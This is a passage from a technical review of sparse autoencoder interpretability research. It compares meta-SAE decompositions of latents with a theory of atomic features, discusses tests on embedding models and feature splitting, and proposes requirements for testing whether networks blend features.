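We also need to know how well the method would do on directions with no shared components, but Leask and colleagues don't report this baseline. GPT-2 Small's layers have 768 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions explain about 6 per cent of a random vector in that space. But a trained model's directions are not spread evenly over the space. If they effectively occupied only 100 dimensions, the best four random ones would explain nearly 40 per cent, without any shared meaning. Fitting the dictionary to the vectors would raise both figures. The 55 per cent could therefore be far above the right baseline or only somewhat above it.

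To check whether the components made sense, the researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. However, the four wrong candidates were random latents, so knowing the latent's rough topic would often be enough to pick it.

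On GPT-2 Large, the penalty against decomposition in *MetaSAEs* reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent. It also separated some meanings that an ordinary SAE had merged, such as "too" in "too hot" and in "me too". The reduction in correlation may be smaller than it looks, because four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215 on this measure, compared with 0.00227 for the one used for comparison. If the figures are comparable, the reduction relative to those four is only about 2 per cent.

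The strongest penalty increased the correlation by about 3 per cent and badly damaged reconstruction. *MetaSAEs* attributes this to forcing apart directions whose overlap reflects real structure in the data. If that is right, some combinations are part of the model's own representations, and a good dictionary should keep them.

### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop a theory in which basic features exist. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features from a large dictionary, then ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same vectors equally well.

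They define a dictionary's *description length* as the largest number of features it needs for any one input. Suppose a dictionary of M features describes every input exactly and has description length K. They prove that, under two conditions, no other exact dictionary has a shorter description length, and any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K features on some input. A dictionary with the same size and description length must be the same dictionary. This lets us define an *atomic feature* as one that we can't replace with a combination of others without making descriptions of the inputs longer.

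Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and whose dictionary has room for very few words. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space and shorten most descriptions. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk". The dictionary would then have two words, as many as with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree would take both of them ("nosidewalk sidewalktree") instead of one. In vectors, if "tree" is (1, 0) and "sidewalk" is (0, 1), then "sidewalktree" is (1, 1), and describing a lone tree requires adding "nosidewalk", which is (0, −1).

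One condition of the theorem is that every set of K features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. The toy data on which SAEs learned "red square" instead of "red" and "square" break this condition because no input was both red and blue, so the theorem doesn't contradict that result.

The other condition applies to the dictionaries. If B is the matrix of a dictionary's directions and k its description length, then for some fixed γ above zero,

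$$\lVert Bv\rVert \ge \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert$$

must hold for every list v with at most 2k non-zero entries. This guarantees that two different short descriptions never produce the same vector.

This condition matters more for blending. Suppose the "zebra" direction is exactly 0.7 times "horse" plus 0.7 times "striped". Then a list with 1 for "zebra" and −0.7 for each of the other two produces the zero vector, which the condition forbids whenever descriptions may use two or more features. The theory therefore excludes such exact blends from the atomic features by assumption. In such a network, "horse" and "striped" could be atomic, and "zebra" would be this combination of them.

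An SAE is usually too small to hold every atomic feature and never reconstructs activations perfectly, so Peng and colleagues also prove a *recovery principle*. If an SAE uses the right number of latents per input and gets close to the lowest possible error, it recovers an atomic feature that is frequent enough compared with the total frequency of the features that don't fit. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

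The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features it covers is only the square root of the number of latents, up to a constant. For 10,000 latents, that is on the order of 100 features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine can compare with others. The GPT-2 experiments instead used a vector for each token inside a model that predicts text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of about 90 million texts. They describe testing the theory on the internal layers of language models as a natural next step.

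The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron directions matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Fewer directions persisted at some other sizes, such as 32,768 latents, where 48 per cent of the Gemini directions and 39 per cent of the Nemotron directions did.

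Chance differences between training runs account for some of the missing matches. When the researchers retrained the 32,768-latent Gemini SAE from different random weights, only 54 per cent of its directions had a match in the new version. In the GPT-2 experiments, 94 per cent of latents had a match of the same quality in another SAE of equal size. The research group EleutherAI suggests that stability may depend on the type of SAE, since earlier work had found SAEs with an L1 penalty quite stable. The GPT-2 SAEs used an L1 penalty, while those for the embedding models used TopK.

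Another prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share features. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five datasets, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the SAE directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components (median 1 per cent).

Some of the collections overlapped, which may have raised the highest figures. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they must be at right angles to one another, and when several carry similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way.

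Features that appeared more often in the texts were more likely to persist and to match across collections, as the recovery principle predicts. But a frequent combination could behave the same way. If a network represents "zebra" as a combination of other directions and zebras appear often in the texts, every large SAE might learn the same "zebra" direction. Persistence therefore shows that a feature is stable but doesn't establish that it is atomic.

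The third prediction is that a large enough SAE should have latents both for a general "parent" feature, such as words starting with "a", and for its "children", such as words starting with "ab". The researchers measured how well single latents detected word prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups that species belong to. At every level of all three hierarchies, average detection was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

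Some parent features vanished in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. The table shows the percentage of words with each prefix that activated the Gemini SAE's general "starts with a" latent.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The two smaller SAEs also allowed only 32 latents to be active at once, while the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues used a limit of 128 at every size, the parent no longer vanished and returned. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The original result is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of dictionary size, but it fits the earlier finding that SAEs mix features when this limit is too low.

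### Latents as molecules

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by comparing features to atoms and some latents to *molecules*, which are sums of several atomic directions. Suppose the network has separate features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If an SAE has only one latent for them, the best latent is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and it is active for every pet. With two latents, the best pair is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Neither is active for all pets, although both contain the "pet" direction. With three latents, the SAE can represent each feature separately.

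The researchers looked for this pattern by treating the latents of the largest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for atomic features. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the direction for "ab" words was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The directions for "ap" and "as" words included about as much of the "a" direction. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, a single latent responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

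These examples illustrate the account but don't test it independently, because using the largest SAE as the reference assumes its latents are atomic. Peng and colleagues present the molecular model as a sketch that needs systematic tests.

Even with enough latents, a child's direction is not unique. Suppose "pet" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" adds (0, 1), and a photograph of a dog has the vector (1, 1). We can get the same vector by doubling the strength of "pet" and giving "dog" the direction (−1, 1). Both versions use two features, which are active on the same photographs. The theory therefore predicts when parent and child features are active in such families, but it doesn't determine how much of the parent's direction belongs to the child.

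This is a serious limitation for measuring blends. Zebras are always striped, so activations alone may not determine how much of "striped" the "zebra" direction contains. "Zebra" also has two parent concepts, "horse" and "striped", but the proof covers families with one parent and two children.

### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies found latents that are combinations, but their predictions for larger dictionaries differ. Leask and colleagues think larger SAEs are unlikely to find canonical units, because the sparsity penalty favours increasingly specific combinations. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to separate molecules into atoms if enough latents can be active at once.

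The GPT-2 experiments did not meet that condition. The SAE dictionary grew 64-fold, from 768 to 49,152 latents, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 42, so a supporter of the atomic theory would expect many molecules in the larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues make the same argument about the large SAEs that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco places lie near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They predict that such latents should overlap less with a weaker sparsity penalty.

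Their own evidence for this prediction is limited. They compared the directions of 22 latents for words starting with "a" in two Gemini SAEs. The median cosine similarity between these directions was 0.144 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the larger dictionary.

The studies also use "atomic" in different senses. For Leask and colleagues, a latent is not atomic if its direction decomposes into others. Peng and colleagues consider a feature atomic if replacing it makes descriptions longer. "Einstein" could be atomic in only the second sense, since its direction may overlap with "scientist" and "German" while the rest of it carries information that no short combination can supply. The condition on dictionaries allows such overlap. For example, if four perpendicular atomic directions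 explain 55 per cent of a fifth, the condition holds for these five with γ up to about 0.51.

Both results can therefore be true. They would conflict only if the decomposition were complete or if latents remained just as decomposable with the right number active. To test this, one could train several SAEs of the same size, each allowing more active latents than the last, and run a meta-SAE on each. If the atomic theory is right, the share of variance explained should fall towards the baseline for random directions. Neither study ran this experiment, which would also have to use one kind of model throughout.

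An SAE could also find the right features and still describe a text's meaning poorly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined the whole set of latents active on an input. In a toy model, the sets combined as expected if each latent contributed its own part of the meaning. On natural text, controlled changes in meaning did not correspond well to changes in the set. This is preliminary evidence against treating active latents as a list of basic concepts, although errors in the SAE could also explain the poor correspondence.

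### What a test of blending needs

A test should use only a few components, because any direction in a full layer can be written as a combination of enough others. Researchers should choose the number of components, such as four, before looking at the results. The components should also be concepts that researchers identified independently, not ones that the fitting procedure produces.

The fit then has to beat a baseline of random directions with *matched covariance*. Researchers measure how the real component directions are spread over the layer's dimensions and draw the same number of random directions with the same spread. They then fit the concept using as many random directions as the original fit used real ones. Without the matching, a fit can look impressive merely because a model's directions are concentrated in a small part of the space. For example, when Uselis and colleagues tested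 how well sums of parts fit image embeddings, even their random baseline explained a good share of the variance.

Scores for how well people or models can describe latents also need a baseline. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with such random baselines.

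The weights must also fit the concept's meaning, because components such as science, fame and a country would be plausible for almost any famous scientist. Researchers could test this more strictly by predicting the weights beforehand, for example from how often "zebra" occurs with "horse" and "striped" in the training text, and then comparing them with the fitted weights. Repeating the comparison with the concepts' names shuffled would show how often the weights agree by chance.

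Finally, changing a component should change the concept in the expected way. If "zebra" contains "striped", removing that part from the "zebra" direction should make the model less likely to mention stripes without changing its answers about hooves. An equally large change in a random direction should not have this effect. Shi and colleagues likewise reserve the strongest claims about a feature for studies that intervene on it and measure the change in behaviour.

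Members of the meta-SAE team tried something similar with cities in GPT-2 Small. Replacing the whole "Tokyo" latent with the "Paris" latent changed the model's preferred answers for country, continent, language and currency together. Replacing only some meta-latents could make French the preferred language and the euro the preferred currency without changing the country or continent, though sometimes only by a small margin. The researchers tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, so some successes could be luck. In one edit, a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" changed Tokyo's country to France, though that ending has no obvious connection with either city.

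The table shows how far these studies and the earlier work on absorption met the four requirements.

| Study | Few components | Matched random baseline | Weights that fit the meaning | Intervention on a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | Yes, about four | No | Partly: the labels fit, but nobody predicted the weights | Informal, on three cities |
| *MetaSAEs* | Yes, about eight | No, only ordinary SAEs | Not tested | No |
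| Peng and colleagues, on molecules | Yes, in selected examples | No | Partly: the theory predicts which parts appear | No |
| *A is for Absorption* | Yes, a word and its first letter | No | Partly: the first letter fits, but nobody predicted its weight | Yes |

The absorption study had the best intervention, but it also showed that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can combine features that are at right angles in the network. A test of whether the network itself combines features should therefore take the concept's direction from labelled examples or the network's weights, and use an SAE only to suggest candidates.

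Such a test should work on a network whose features are known before anyone applies it to a language model. The autoencoders trained on Wikipedia word lists would suit this, because every feature is a word and researchers can predict the weights from word counts. They could then shuffle each word independently across the passages, which keeps its frequency but destroys its relations to other words, and retrain the network. The test should find no blends in the retrained network.
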